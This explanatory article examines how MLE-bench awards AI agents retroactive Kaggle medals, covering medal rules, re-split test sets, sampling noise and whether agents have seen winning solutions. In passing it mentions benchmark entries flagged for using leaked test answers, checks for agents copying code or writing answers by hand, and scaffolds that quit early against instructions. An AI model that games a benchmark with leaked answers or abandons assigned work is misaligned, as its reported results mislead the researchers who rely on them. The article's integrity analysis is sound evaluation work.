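# Scoring AI agents against frozen historical Kaggle leaderboards

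## What is a Kaggle medal, and how can an AI agent be given one years later?

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning contests. A company, university or research group posts a prediction problem with data and often prize money, teams compete to build the most accurate model, and Kaggle gives bronze, silver and gold medals to those that finish near the top. Since 2024, AI researchers have used contests that ended years ago to test AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code on its own. The agent produces an entry from the old data, and the researchers look up where its score falls on the final ranking of the human teams. This ranking is called a frozen leaderboard because new human entries can no longer change it. An agent whose score would have placed high enough gets a retroactive medal. An entrant wins a contemporaneous medal while the contest is running,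 under its rules and against the other teams competing at the time.

Much of this work uses MLE-bench, a set of 75 old Kaggle contests that OpenAI released in October 2024. The best agent at the time reached medal standard in 16.9% of its attempts, and the best agent two years later did so in 78.2%. How far these figures can be compared with people's results depends on how teams earn medals and how researchers reconstruct them for agents.

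### How a contest works

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) reprints the brief of a fairly typical contest, Predicting Molecular Properties, which closed in August 2019. The hosts, a group from four British universities, wanted a fast way to predict the scalar coupling constant, which measures the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Exact calculation can take days or weeks per molecule. The hosts published about 4.66 million atom pairs with the right answers (the training data) and about 2.5 million without them (the test data). A team trains a model on the training data, runs it on the test data and uploads a table with one predicted number for each atom pair. Kaggle holds the missing answers and uses them to compute the score.

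The hosts fix the scoring formula, or metric, in advance. Here it was the logarithm of the average error, taken separately for each type of coupling and then averaged over the types:

score = (1/T) Σₜ ln[ (1/nₜ) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| ]

T is the number of coupling types, nₜ the number of atom pairs of type t, yᵢ the true value and ŷᵢ the prediction. A lower score is better, and because of the logarithm, a 1% cut in error improves the score by the same amount for every type. Other contests use other metrics, so raw scores from different contests can't be meaningfully combined. Ranks and medals appeal to benchmark builders largely because they can be roughly combined across contests.

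A contest's page shows the prizes, whether medals are on offer, how many teams have entered and how much time is left, according to Packt's *Stages of a competition*, a chapter of a handbook for entrants. The largest contests draw several thousand teams. Entrants can often submit up to five times a day and get a score for each submission.

With that feedback, a team making five entries a day for three months gets about 450 chances to find a model that happens to suit the test data. Kaggle therefore splits the test data in two. It uses one part for the public leaderboard, which is visible during the contest, and the rest for the private leaderboard, which it reveals at the end and which alone decides medals. The split is usually random, or by date for forecasting tasks. Entrants receive all the test rows but aren't told which part each row belongs to, according to Packt's *Snooping on the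 leaderboard*. Before the deadline, a team chooses which submissions will count, normally two, and is ranked by their private score, which Packt's notebook guide calls the final score.

In some newer Kaggle contests, called "code contests", entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on test data that they never see.

### The medal rules

The number of medals depends on the number of teams. Chan and colleagues set out the rules as they stood in 2024:

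| Medal | Under 100 teams | 100 to 249 teams | 250 to 999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

In a contest with 1,221 teams, gold goes to the top 10 plus 0.2% of the field. That comes to 12.4, and dropping the fraction makes rank 12 the last gold. Silver extends to the top 5%, or rank 61, and bronze to the top 10%, or rank 122. The private scores at ranks 12, 61 and 122 are the thresholds for gold, silver and bronze. An agent retroactively gets the highest medal whose threshold its score matches or beats. Dropping the fraction agrees with the gold ranks that *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists for MLE-bench contests: 12 among 1,152 teams, 13 among 1,688 and 16 among 3,330.

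A given medal reflects only roughly the same level of achievement in every contest, though Chan and colleagues write that the sliding scale should make it similar. Bronze requires finishing in the top 40% in a field of 200 teams, but in the top 10% in a field of 2,000. Gold goes to one team in ten in a small contest and to about one in 200 in a contest with 3,330 teams. A large field may also include more casual entrants, which would make a given percentile easier to reach. Large fields are common in this kind of testing. Ten of the 17 leaderboards in *MLE-World* (2026), a study of how well a model can predict the results of machine-learning experiments, had more than 1,000 teams.

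### Two ways to score a latecomer

To find out how an agent would have done in a closed contest, a researcher needs a score that can be compared with the human ones. There are two practical ways to get it.

In a late submission, the researcher uploads the agent's entry to Kaggle after the deadline, and Kaggle scores it with the same hidden test data and grader it used for the human teams, without changing the ranking. This requires Kaggle to keep the contest open to late entries and its grading service running, and the researcher needs an account and a connection to the site. For a code contest, Kaggle must also supply the computing power. *Submission & Leaderboard*, a page from a personal project on the ISIC-2024 contest, reports that the test file entrants can download there is a three-row placeholder, so the only way to get a private score is to have Kaggle run the notebook.

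A re-split requires much less from Kaggle. The researcher divides the published training data, whose answers are public, into two parts. The larger part becomes the agent's training data, and the rest, with its answers removed, becomes a new test set. The researcher writes a program to grade the agent's predictions locally using the contest's metric, then compares the result with the saved leaderboard. Kaggle only has to let people download the data and see the final ranking, under a licence that permits the reuse. After that, the test can be run offline any number of times.

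With a re-split, the agent and the human teams are scored on different test sets, and the agent has less training data. In the molecular contest, setting aside a tenth of the training data leaves the agent about 4.2 million atom pairs, while the human teams had 4.66 million. Only experiments can show whether the agent's score on the held-out tenth is comparable to the human teams' scores on the original 2.5 million test pairs, and the answer may differ between contests.

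### How OpenAI built MLE-bench

MLE-bench relies mostly on re-splits. It started from the 5,673 finished contests in Meta Kaggle, Kaggle's public record of its own activity, as of May 2024. Contests organised by Kaggle's users were dropped because Kaggle vets them less strictly, and the remaining 586 were screened by hand. At least two machine-learning engineers reviewed each contest in the final set, looking for problems that call for present-day machine-learning skills, with a complete description, a metric that an ordinary computer can calculate, a licence that allows reuse, and data that is not already a standard exercise outside Kaggle. Seventy-five contests passed, which had offered $1,948,016 in prizes in total, and seven more serve for practice while developers tune their agents.

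The training and test data had to come from the same distribution, because otherwise a new test set taken from the training data would not be fair. This requirement tends to exclude contests whose hidden data differed in kind from the published data, which are some of the harder ones to win. The 75 are a sample of the Kaggle contests that can be reconstructed, so a medal rate on them may not hold for Kaggle as a whole.

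For most contests, the builders set aside 10% of the original training data as the new test set, except where that made no sense. They kept the original test set for four of the 75 contests, whose test answers had since become public, according to their list of datasets. To check a new split, they scored the contest's example submission on the old and new test sets and looked for similar scores.

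MLE-bench uses private leaderboards saved between May and August 2024, because some Kaggle entries had overfitted the public ones. It applies the medal rules to every contest, including those in which Kaggle awarded no medals, so an agent can receive a retroactive gold in a contest where no human received one.

The builders labelled each contest's complexity by how long they judged an experienced engineer today would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models. The 22 low-complexity contests would take under two hours, the 38 medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high ones more than ten. The low-complexity contests also make up MLE-bench Lite, which developers often run alone to save money. Chan and colleagues' 2025 conference slides give the size of its data as 158 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 terabytes for the full set.

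The rules for agents only partly match Kaggle's. An agent must train a model that makes the predictions, and may not fill in answers from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. The builders supply one program that searches an agent's logs for violations and another that compares its code with the contest's 50 leading public notebooks and flags any similarity above 60%. An agent may check its file's format as often as it likes, but the checker returns no score. In this respect, an agent in the standard set-up is at a disadvantage, because it can measure its progress only on validation data that it sets aside itself, while human entrants could also see their scores on the public leaderboard.

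### Scaffolds and the first result

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called a scaffold, to give it the task, run its code, return the output and prompt it for the next step. The scaffold behind the first headline result was AIDE, which Weco AI had built for Kaggle-style problems. AIDE prompts the model for a complete script, runs it and records the validation score or error message. It then picks an earlier script and prompts the model to repair it if it crashed or improve it if it worked. The scripts form a tree, with each new version linked to the one it modifies. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes these operations as drafting, debugging and improvement. In OpenAI's experiments, AIDE repeated this process until 24 hours had passed or the tree held 500 scripts, then submitted the version it judged best.

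AIDE's persistence helped it earn more medals. Using GPT-4o, it earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for OpenHands and 0.8% for MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds using the same model. Those two often quit early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to use the whole day.

Chan and colleagues reported their main result on 10 October 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, running in AIDE with one mid-range graphics processor, had a medal rate of 16.9%. The medal rate is the share of attempts that reach at least the bronze threshold, with attempts that produce no valid file counted as failures. The same agent beat the median human team in 29.4% of attempts. Its medal rate was 34.3% on low-complexity contests, 8.8% on medium ones and 10.0% on high ones. More than half of its medals were gold.

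Medal rate depends on thresholds, so it can rank agents differently from a measure that uses the whole leaderboard. *MLE-World* compares several versions of an AIDE-style agent on its 17 contests. Plain AIDE won gold twice as often as a variant called Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%), but Fusion beat 10.4 percentage points more of the human field on average, partly because it produced valid entries more often.

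Repeated attempts change the number a great deal. If an agent makes n attempts at a contest and c of them earn a medal, the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes at least one medal is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. Averaged over the 75 contests, o1-preview went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. Anyone who reads a medal rate has to know which of these quantities it is.

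### Medal rates in 2026

The 2024 figures are out of date. By spring 2026, the best entries on the benchmark's public ranking scored about 61%, excluding those flagged for using leaked answers, one of which had reached 77.8%.

*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports what appears to be the highest medal rate in later work that counts medals in the usual way, 78.2%. Its system has two agents, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, take turns in a shared workspace. An agent hands over after at most five experiments, and its partner starts with an empty memory but inherits the code, trained models and results. In the last 15 minutes, one agent reviews the candidates and picks the final entry. Each contest took six hours on a single graphics processor of the type OpenAI used in 2024, and the agents never saw a test score. The system won medals in 84.8% of low-complexity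 contests, 80.7% of medium and 62.2% of high, and beat the median human team in 90.7% of all contests. The stronger agent reached a medal rate of 72.4% working alone.

In November, Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% for their own agent with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours, in one run each. They call 76.0% the highest rate on the complete benchmark, but the October result was higher, at 78.2%. Each of the 75 contests is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the two results are less than two contests apart. When Li, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.6-sol start instead of Claude Opus 5, their rate fell to 73.3%. The systems differ more in gold medals, which the October system won in 53.8% of contests and the November system in 25.3%.

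*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, with medals in 60 of the 75 contests (80.0%). It counts the attempt in each contest that scored highest on the official grader, after removing attempts that failed an integrity review. A human team has to choose its final entries before it sees the private scores. Picking the best attempt afterwards is closer to pass@k with a large k, so the 80.0% is not directly comparable to the 78.2%. The same paper gives 73.3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using Claude Opus 4.8. Pooling attempts can also have a modest effect. *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes another agent, reports at least one medal in 54 of the 75 contests (72.0%) when all runs are pooled, compared with a rate of 70.2% per run.

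Specialised scaffolds no longer help as they did in 2024. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran two generations of a DeepSeek model on 16 of the contests, using the developer's general-purpose program and three scaffolds other teams had built for machine learning. With the older model, the best specialised scaffold reached 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for the general program. With the newer model, the general program reached 77.1% in six hours, while the best specialised scaffold reached 68.8% in 24 hours. The researchers switched off the stores of task knowledge that some scaffolds normally start with, so the comparison may understate how well those scaffolds perform. Still, the results suggest that much of the recent rise comes from the underlying models.

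### What the benchmark's authors claim

Chan and colleagues' central claim is that MLE-bench awards medals "as if the agent were participating in the competition at the time". In their conclusion, they add that the benchmark allows a direct comparison between agents and human competitors.

Kaggle requires five gold medals for the title of Grandmaster, and o1-preview averaged seven golds per pass through the benchmark. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different contests. Counted the same way, the October 2026 system wins about 40 golds in one pass, at six hours per contest. If these were equivalent to medals won on Kaggle, they would amount to an extraordinary career there, so the equivalence needs close examination.

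The MLE-bench paper itself raises several doubts about these medals. Some of the contests gave no medals, and the test sets and grading code are not the originals. In many cases the agents use newer technology than the human entrants had, which may make old contests easier, and the complexity labels will probably need revising as tools improve. The contests, their winning solutions and perhaps even the test answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. The paper's tests of GPT-4o found no systematic effect from this, but there is no guarantee for later models. The agents also had a day where people often had weeks or months.

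In their 2025 slides, they call the comparisons with human baselines "not apples-to-apples", which is blunter than the paper. The paper supports comparability with the checks on example submissions and a further check that gold-level submissions score in line with the human leaderboard. These checks cover the data and the grader, but not time, tools or prior exposure. The human baseline comes only from the saved leaderboards, and no group of people was tested under the agents' conditions.

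## Was the agent tested on the same data as the humans?

In 71 of the 75 MLE-bench contests, the agent was not tested on the same data as the humans. MLE-bench re-split the data for these contests but kept the original medal thresholds, so awarding an agent a medal means comparing its score on one test set with people's scores on another.

Some of the resulting errors favour the agent and others count against it. Only one published experiment, in *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025), appears to have measured the net effect. It found half as many medals on Kaggle's own test data as on the new splits, but it was small and used models that are now old.

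### The new test sets

By default, the builders set aside 10% of the training data, but they often made exceptions. The table shows some contrasting cases from the list Chan and colleagues published. Where the list gives only a ratio, the size of the new set is calculated from it.

| Contest | Original training cases | Original test cases | Training cases left for the agent | Agent's test cases |
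|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 159,571 | 153,164 | 159,571 | 153,164 (the originals) |
| New York taxi fares | 55,423,848 | 9,914 | 55,413,934 | 9,914 |
| APTOS (eye disease) | 3,662 | 1,928 | about 3,296 | about 366 |
| Icebergs in radar images | 1,604 | about 8,424 | about 1,283 | about 321 |
| Leaf classification | 990 | 594 | 891 | 99 |
| HuBMAP (kidney tissue) | 8 | about 10 | 5 | 3 |
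| Vesuvius (ancient scrolls) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the toxic-comment contest, whose original answers are public, an agent has the same training data as the human teams and predicts labels for the same comments. The other three contests with public answers are a second one on toxic comments, one on insults and one on tagging sounds. In the taxi contest, the new test set has as many rides as the original and takes up almost none of the training data, so its size should cause little trouble.

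The Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society (APTOS) asked entrants to grade diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The contest's original test set may have been much larger than the table suggests. *Cross-Country Datasets*, the organiser's page, also gives 1,928 test eyes, but *Diabetic Retinopathy*, an entrant's account of the contest, puts the full test set at about 13,000 images, with 70% of them used for the private leaderboard. The 1,928 were probably the images that entrants could download. If so, about 9,100 images decided the human medals, 25 times as many as decide an agent's medals.

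In the smallest contests, a single test case can decide the result. In HuBMAP, entrants outlined glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in tissue images. Human teams trained on eight images, and Kaggle scored them on about ten. An agent trains on five and is scored on three. Each image contains many glomeruli, so the score is based on more than three measurements, but glomeruli in the same image are likely to be similarly easy or hard to outline.

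Later benchmarks have kept the method. *iML* (2026) uses 16 contests from 2021 to 2025 and sets aside 20% of the training data for testing. This makes the test set twice as large as MLE-bench's usual one but leaves the agent with less training data.

### Which errors help the agent, and which hurt it

Losing training data hurts the agent, but usually only a little. For many problems, it is plausible that a model's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of training examples. Losing 10% of the data would then raise the error rate by about 3%, for example from 10.0% to 10.3%. Losing three images out of eight, as in HuBMAP, would raise it by about 15%. The share lost is larger still in a contest on detecting whale calls, where human teams had four days of recordings to train on and agents have two.

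Some agents then split the remaining data again. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes one that trains on 80% of the labelled data it receives and uses the rest to guide its search and choose a final model. After a re-split that removes 10% of the original training set, this agent trains on 72% of the data the human teams had. The human teams also held back validation data, but they took it from the full training set.

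A random split tends to help the agent, because the new test cases may resemble the training cases more closely than the original test cases did. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a contest outside MLE-bench in which entrants predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. The test data include rules that never appear in the training data, so the agent validates its model by leaving out one rule at a time. If a benchmark builder drew a new test set at random from the training data, the same rules would appear in both sets, and the agent would no longer have to handle rules it hadn't seen.

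Chan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with their same-distribution rule, and they often split the data carefully too. For a contest on lung disease, they kept all of each patient's data on one side of the split. For a contest on H&M's customers, they used the last seven days of purchases as the test set, because the original contest had also asked for predictions a week ahead.

It is hard to be sure that two sets match, though. *aptos2019 blindness detection*, another entrant's notes on the APTOS contest, records a model that scored 0.791 on the public leaderboard and 0.913 on the private one. That gap looks too large for chance, so the two parts of the hidden data probably differed. If so, a random tenth of the training data can't match both. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site's contests, reports that public and private scores were on entirely different scales in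 the RSNA-MICCAI brain tumour contest, which is also in MLE-bench. In such cases, the new test set could be easier or harder than the private test data.

Some of the splits have known faults. For a contest on recognising spoken commands, MLE-bench's preparation script puts recordings of the same speakers in both the training and test data. This helps the agent, which can learn those speakers' voices. The script also leaves far more kinds of label in the test answers than it should, so an agent that follows the contest's instructions and uses only the intended labels would lose points on the extra ones. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged both faults, but nobody seems to have measured which affects scores more.

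The split for a contest on harmful brain activity is more ambiguous. It never divides a spectrogram, a chart of the brain's electrical signals, between the training and test sets, but it may put different recordings from the same patient in both. That makes the contest easier than the original only if the human teams had to make predictions for new patients.

Preparation faults can also make a contest much harder. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) describes one in Predicting Molecular Properties, a contest about magnetic coupling between atoms. Kaggle gave human teams the three-dimensional structure of every molecule, but MLE-bench's script supplies structures only for the training molecules. The coupling depends on that structure, so an agent has to make its predictions without the main input. An agent that wins no medal has therefore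 failed at a harder task than the human teams were given.

The maintainers know about this fault too, but they have postponed repairs to avoid invalidating results already on the benchmark's ranking. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore repaired the files themselves, along with those of three contests that leaked test answers. Their repairs leave the splits and the answers unchanged. Medal rates are not strictly comparable between a paper that used the repaired files and one that did not, even when both name the same contests.

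*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) objects that MLE-bench's scripts give the agent tidier data than an engineer would normally start with, so the benchmark may overstate the agent's abilities. The objection is reasonable for engineering work in general, but it is weaker for a comparison with Kaggle teams, who also received prepared files.

The builders also had to rewrite the grading code from each contest's description. In the molecular contest, the average error for each type of coupling has a floor of 10⁻⁹, so the best possible score is about −20.72. A mistake in the code, even in a small detail like this, could raise or lower an agent's score.

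### How far chance can move a score

Even with a perfectly prepared test set, a score depends partly on which cases happen to be in it. For a model with true accuracy p, tested on n independent cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If the true accuracy is 0.90, the standard error is 0.016 on 366 cases and 0.007 on 1,928. In 95% of random test sets, the measured accuracy would fall between about 0.87 and 0.93 at the smaller size and between about 0.89 and 0.91 at the larger. These figures give only a rough idea of the error in APTOS, which uses quadratic weighted kappa rather than accuracy. Kappa measures agreement with the true grades, and this version penalises each mistake by the square of its distance from the right grade.

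Medal thresholds are often closer together than this. Kulibaba and colleagues list them for 15 of the low-complexity contests. In a 2020 contest on plant diseases, bronze required a score of 0.9736 and gold 0.9784, a gap of about 0.005. The metric there is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly. But the new test set has only about 182 images, so the standard error is probably larger than the gap.

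Large test sets mostly remove the problem. In a contest on converting written English to its spoken form, silver required an accuracy only 0.001 higher than bronze. But the new test set has about a million items, so the standard error is about 0.0001 if the items are independent.

Chance also matters less when all entrants are scored on the same cases. If a test set contains many hard images, everyone's score falls and the ranking changes little. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate, and on 4% of images one is right and the other wrong. If both are scored on the same 1,928 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.04/1,928), or about 0.005. If one is scored on 366 images and the other on a separate 1,928, the standard error is √(0.016² + 0.007²), or about 0.017. The agent and the human teams were scored on different images, so in this example the standard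 error of their comparison is almost four times as large.

This noise can change an agent's overall medal rate. An agent whose true accuracy is one percentage point below a fixed threshold has about a 1 in 4 chance of reaching it on 366 cases, compared with 1 in 14 on 1,928. An agent one point above the threshold has the same chances of missing it. Weak agents, such as those of 2024, are below the threshold in most contests, so noise tends to give them extra medals. The best agents of 2026 reach medal standard in more than three-quarters of contests, so they may well lose more medals than they gain when test sets are small.

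The effect can be large, as the leaf contest shows. Its metric is log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the right species. Bronze required a score of 0.0153 or lower. Suppose an agent is almost perfect but gives the right species a probability of only 1% on a few difficult leaves. Each of these adds 4.6 to the total before averaging. One such leaf among the 99 in the new test set raises the score by 0.047, which rules out a medal. One among the original 594 raises it by only 0.008, so the agent can still win a medal with one difficult leaf, but not with two. If one leaf in 300 is difficult in this way, the agent has a 72% chance of a medal on the new test set and a 41% chance on the original. Its chance is higher on the new set because a set that small often contains no difficult leaves.

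Running the agent several times doesn't solve the problem. Researchers usually do three runs per contest on MLE-bench, which averages out some of the luck in the agent's choices, but every run uses the same test set. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) describes the standard remedy, cross-validation, in which researchers train and test on several splits of the data and average the results. This gives a less variable estimate than a single split, but it would multiply the cost of an already expensive benchmark. The human teams also couldn't be rescored this way, because their saved entries contain predictions only for the original test cases.

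Chan and colleagues expect scores to be comparable with human ones "especially on average", which is a weaker claim than comparability in each contest. Averaging over 75 contests reduces the role of chance, but it won't remove an error that has the same direction in many contests, such as test data that are slightly too easy.

### The same agents on Kaggle's own test data

In August 2025, Kulibaba and colleagues compared agents' scores on MLE-bench's splits with their scores from real Kaggle submissions. They chose 15 low-complexity MLE-bench contests that still accepted late submissions and had no more than a gigabyte of data each. They ran six combinations of scaffold and model and applied Kaggle's medal rules to both sets of scores. The agents won medals in 13 to 27% of contests on MLE-bench's splits and in 7 to 13% on Kaggle. They won medals on both in only 0 to 7% of contests.

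These percentages match whole numbers of medals out of 15:

| Scaffold and model | Medals on MLE-bench's splits | Medals on Kaggle | Contests with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
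| Total | 18 | 9 | 3 |

All six agents won fewer medals on Kaggle than on MLE-bench's splits, and the total fell from 18 to nine. Only three of the 18 medals were matched by a Kaggle medal for the same agent in the same contest. The other six Kaggle medals came in contests where the agent had won nothing on the split. If each agent's medals had been spread at random among the 15 contests, about two would have matched.

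Splits that are too easy could explain the fall, and so could small test sets, which tend to give weak agents extra medals. Five of the 15 contests have new test sets with fewer than 250 cases. The loss of training data can't explain the fall, because on Kaggle the agents could use the full training set, which should have raised their scores.

The evidence is weak, however. Each agent ran once, and a single medal changes its medal rate by 6.7 percentage points. Of the 21 medals that an agent won in only one of the two settings, 15 were on MLE-bench's splits and six on Kaggle. If both settings were equally likely, a division at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the medals as independent when all six agents attempted the same 15 contests and some share a scaffold or a model. One or two contests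 with badly split data could account for several of the lost medals.

The low overlap might also have causes other than the test data. An agent must predict different cases for MLE-bench and for Kaggle, so the two entries may come from different code. Agents' results often vary between runs on the same contest, and an invalid file earns no medal. In their wider tests against Kaggle's leaderboards, Kulibaba and colleagues found that the share of valid submissions affected an agent's overall performance most.

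They also had an interest in the outcome, because they used the fall in medals to argue for their own new benchmark, Kompete-bench, which relies on real Kaggle submissions. The comparison doesn't include their own agent, KompeteAI, although they report a medal rate of 51.5% for it on MLE-bench Lite.

Halving other published medal rates to correct them would be a mistake, because the rates in this experiment were unusually low even on MLE-bench's splits. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 20% of the 15 contests, compared with 34.3% of attempts at all 22 low-complexity contests in OpenAI's tests. For ML-Master, the figures were 27% and 48.5%. The choice of contests probably accounts for part of the gap, and a shorter time limit may account for more.

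Chan and colleagues' own checks suggest otherwise, since example and "gold" submissions both gave results consistent with the human leaderboards. But an example submission often contains the same prediction in every row, such as zero for each atom pair in the molecular contest. Such a file's score can reveal a change in the mix of answers or an error in the grading code, but it can't show whether the cases have become easier to predict. The check is even weaker for ROC-AUC, because a constant prediction scores 0.5 on any test set.

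The gold submissions would be a good test of whether the scores are comparable if they came from a winning team's model retrained on the new split, but a file of correct answers would test only the grader. A new test set can have the right mix of answers and a working grader and still be too easy, so the checks are compatible with Kulibaba and colleagues' result.

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment, and agents have improved a great deal since. On a slightly harder test set, an agent that clears most thresholds by a wide margin would lose few medals, while one that only just clears them could lose many. A medal rate doesn't show how wide those margins are. A better experiment would retrain the final code from a current agent on all the original training data and submit its predictions to every contest that still accepts them. Using the same code for both scores would remove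 the differences between runs, and repeating this for several runs would show how much of any remaining gap is due to chance.

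## Has the agent already seen the winning solutions?

The agent has probably seen some of the winning solutions. All 75 contests in MLE-bench had ended by August 2024, and winners usually explain their methods in public soon after a contest closes. If a language model has been trained since then on a large part of the web, its training data very likely includes some of those explanations. The human teams on the frozen leaderboard competed before the explanations were published.

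This exposure is a form of contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test material. Its effect on medal rates is much less certain. Published tests are good evidence that at least some agents don't copy human code, but they can't show how much an agent gains from having learned the winners' ideas.

### What becomes public after a contest

Kaggle entrants publish runnable code in notebooks, and winners write forum posts describing what worked. For *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks for each of ten MLE-bench contests. For *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,237 forum posts with solutions to 455 Kaggle contests.

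The test answers are public too, either because they came out after the deadline or because the benchmark built its new test set from training data that every entrant could download.

An agent could have memorised the labels themselves. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues showed GPT-4's base model the first few rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic contest, and it reproduced several of the next rows. That dataset is small, appears in many tutorials and isn't in MLE-bench. A model is much less likely to have memorised the 4.66 million coupling constants in the molecular contest, though it could more plausibly have memorised the labels for the 990 leaves in the leaf contest. MLE-bench's log checker flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning entries as written by hand instead of generated by a trained model, but human reviewers judged all of these to be false alarms.

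Test labels can also reach an agent through a public model it downloads. *CoMind* (2025), which describes another agent, notes that such a model may have learned from the contest's original training data, including the cases that MLE-bench now uses for testing. The agent's developers therefore restricted its access to public datasets.

The agent may also reproduce from memory all or part of a notebook it saw in training. Both kinds of copying leave traces that a researcher can look for.

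Strategy absorbed in training is the hardest to detect, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. A winner's post might explain which type of model to use, which faults in the data to correct and which tempting approaches fail. An agent that knows this can write new code and still skip most of the search. Filtering the training data for exact copies of the contest page wouldn't prevent this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that blog posts and solution write-ups can preserve a problem's structure in different words.

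In two runs by Brilliantov and colleagues on the APTOS eye contest, an agent used the same technique with two different language models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. It predicted grades for the unlabelled test photographs, added those predictions to the training data and trained again. None of the other systems whose code they analysed did this on APTOS. Both language models may have learned the technique from posts on that contest, or as a standard trick from many others, and the code would look much the same either way.

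### OpenAI's tests in 2024

Chan and colleagues based their finding of no systematic effect on two tests of GPT-4o, and they also checked medal-winning entries for plagiarism.

They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest. A model tends to give higher probabilities to the words of a document it has seen in training, so they defined familiarity with a document as the average probability of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the ones before it:

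familiarity = (1/n) Σᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The MLE-bench paper tested whether GPT-4o scored higher in contests it was more familiar with. It measured familiarity with a text as the average probability GPT-4o assigned to each token, given the tokens before it, and averaged this over each contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners. It found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's contest score, measured on a scale from the example submission's score to the gold threshold.

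The MLE-bench researchers also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions by hand, removing the contest's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o in AIDE had a medal rate of 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions, over ten runs, and 8.5% with the originals.

A plagiarism detector called Dolos compares an agent's code with the leading notebooks. It ignores variable and function names and looks for shared sequences of 23 tokens. No medal-winning entry by GPT-4o or o1-preview in AIDE exceeded the 60% limit.

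The researchers tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because Google's interface repeatedly blocked its output as "recitation", meaning text too close to existing material. The model may have been reproducing solutions it had already seen, or the filter may only have been triggered by routine code that appears in thousands of notebooks.

### What those tests could have missed

The comparison of medal rates is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The standard errors were 0.6 percentage points for the original descriptions and 1.0 for the rewritten ones, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in medal rate after rewriting runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5%, so a drop of 2.4 points would mean that more than a quarter of its medals depended on recognising the contest from its description.

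GPT-4o was also too weak an agent to benefit much from knowing the winner's method, because its code often failed. In AIDE, it produced a valid entry in only 54.9% of attempts. The October 2026 system with the 78.2% medal rate can turn a plan into working code, so it could gain many more medals from the same knowledge than GPT-4o could.

Rewriting the description doesn't hide the contest very well either. The published example, for the molecular contest, omits the four universities and the background on magnetic resonance, but keeps the phrase "scalar coupling constant", file names such as mulliken_charges.csv and the original row numbers from the example submission. A model trained on the winners' posts could easily recognise the task from these details. In other contests, the data alone could be enough to identify the task.

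The familiarity test is also limited, because it can detect an effect only if the model knows some contests better than others. If GPT-4o had read the leading posts for nearly all 75 contests, its exposure would vary little, and the test might find no correlation even if the posts had raised every score. Token probability also depends on how predictable the writing is, which adds noise.

Brilliantov and colleagues point out that Dolos's default score is low when a short file copies part of a long one, because it divides the shared code by the combined code of both files. Suppose an agent copies its entire script, which has 500 distinct sequences, from a notebook with 2,000. The similarity is 500/2,000, or 25%, far below the 60% limit.

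### Evidence on newer models

Brilliantov and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most thorough check for copied code. They gathered 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench contests and compared each with every saved version of their agent's code, for a total of 924,750 pairs. They measured containment, the share of the smaller file that also appears in the other one, instead of using Dolos's default score. Containment would be 100% in the example above. They flagged a pair only if both its containment and its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions.

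No pair met that standard. Containment was 2% or less in 99% of the agent's pairs, while the corresponding figure for pairs of human solutions was 45%. Most of the pairs compare code from different contests, which would have little in common anyway, but about 62,000 compare code from the same contest. It looks very unlikely that this agent copied code.

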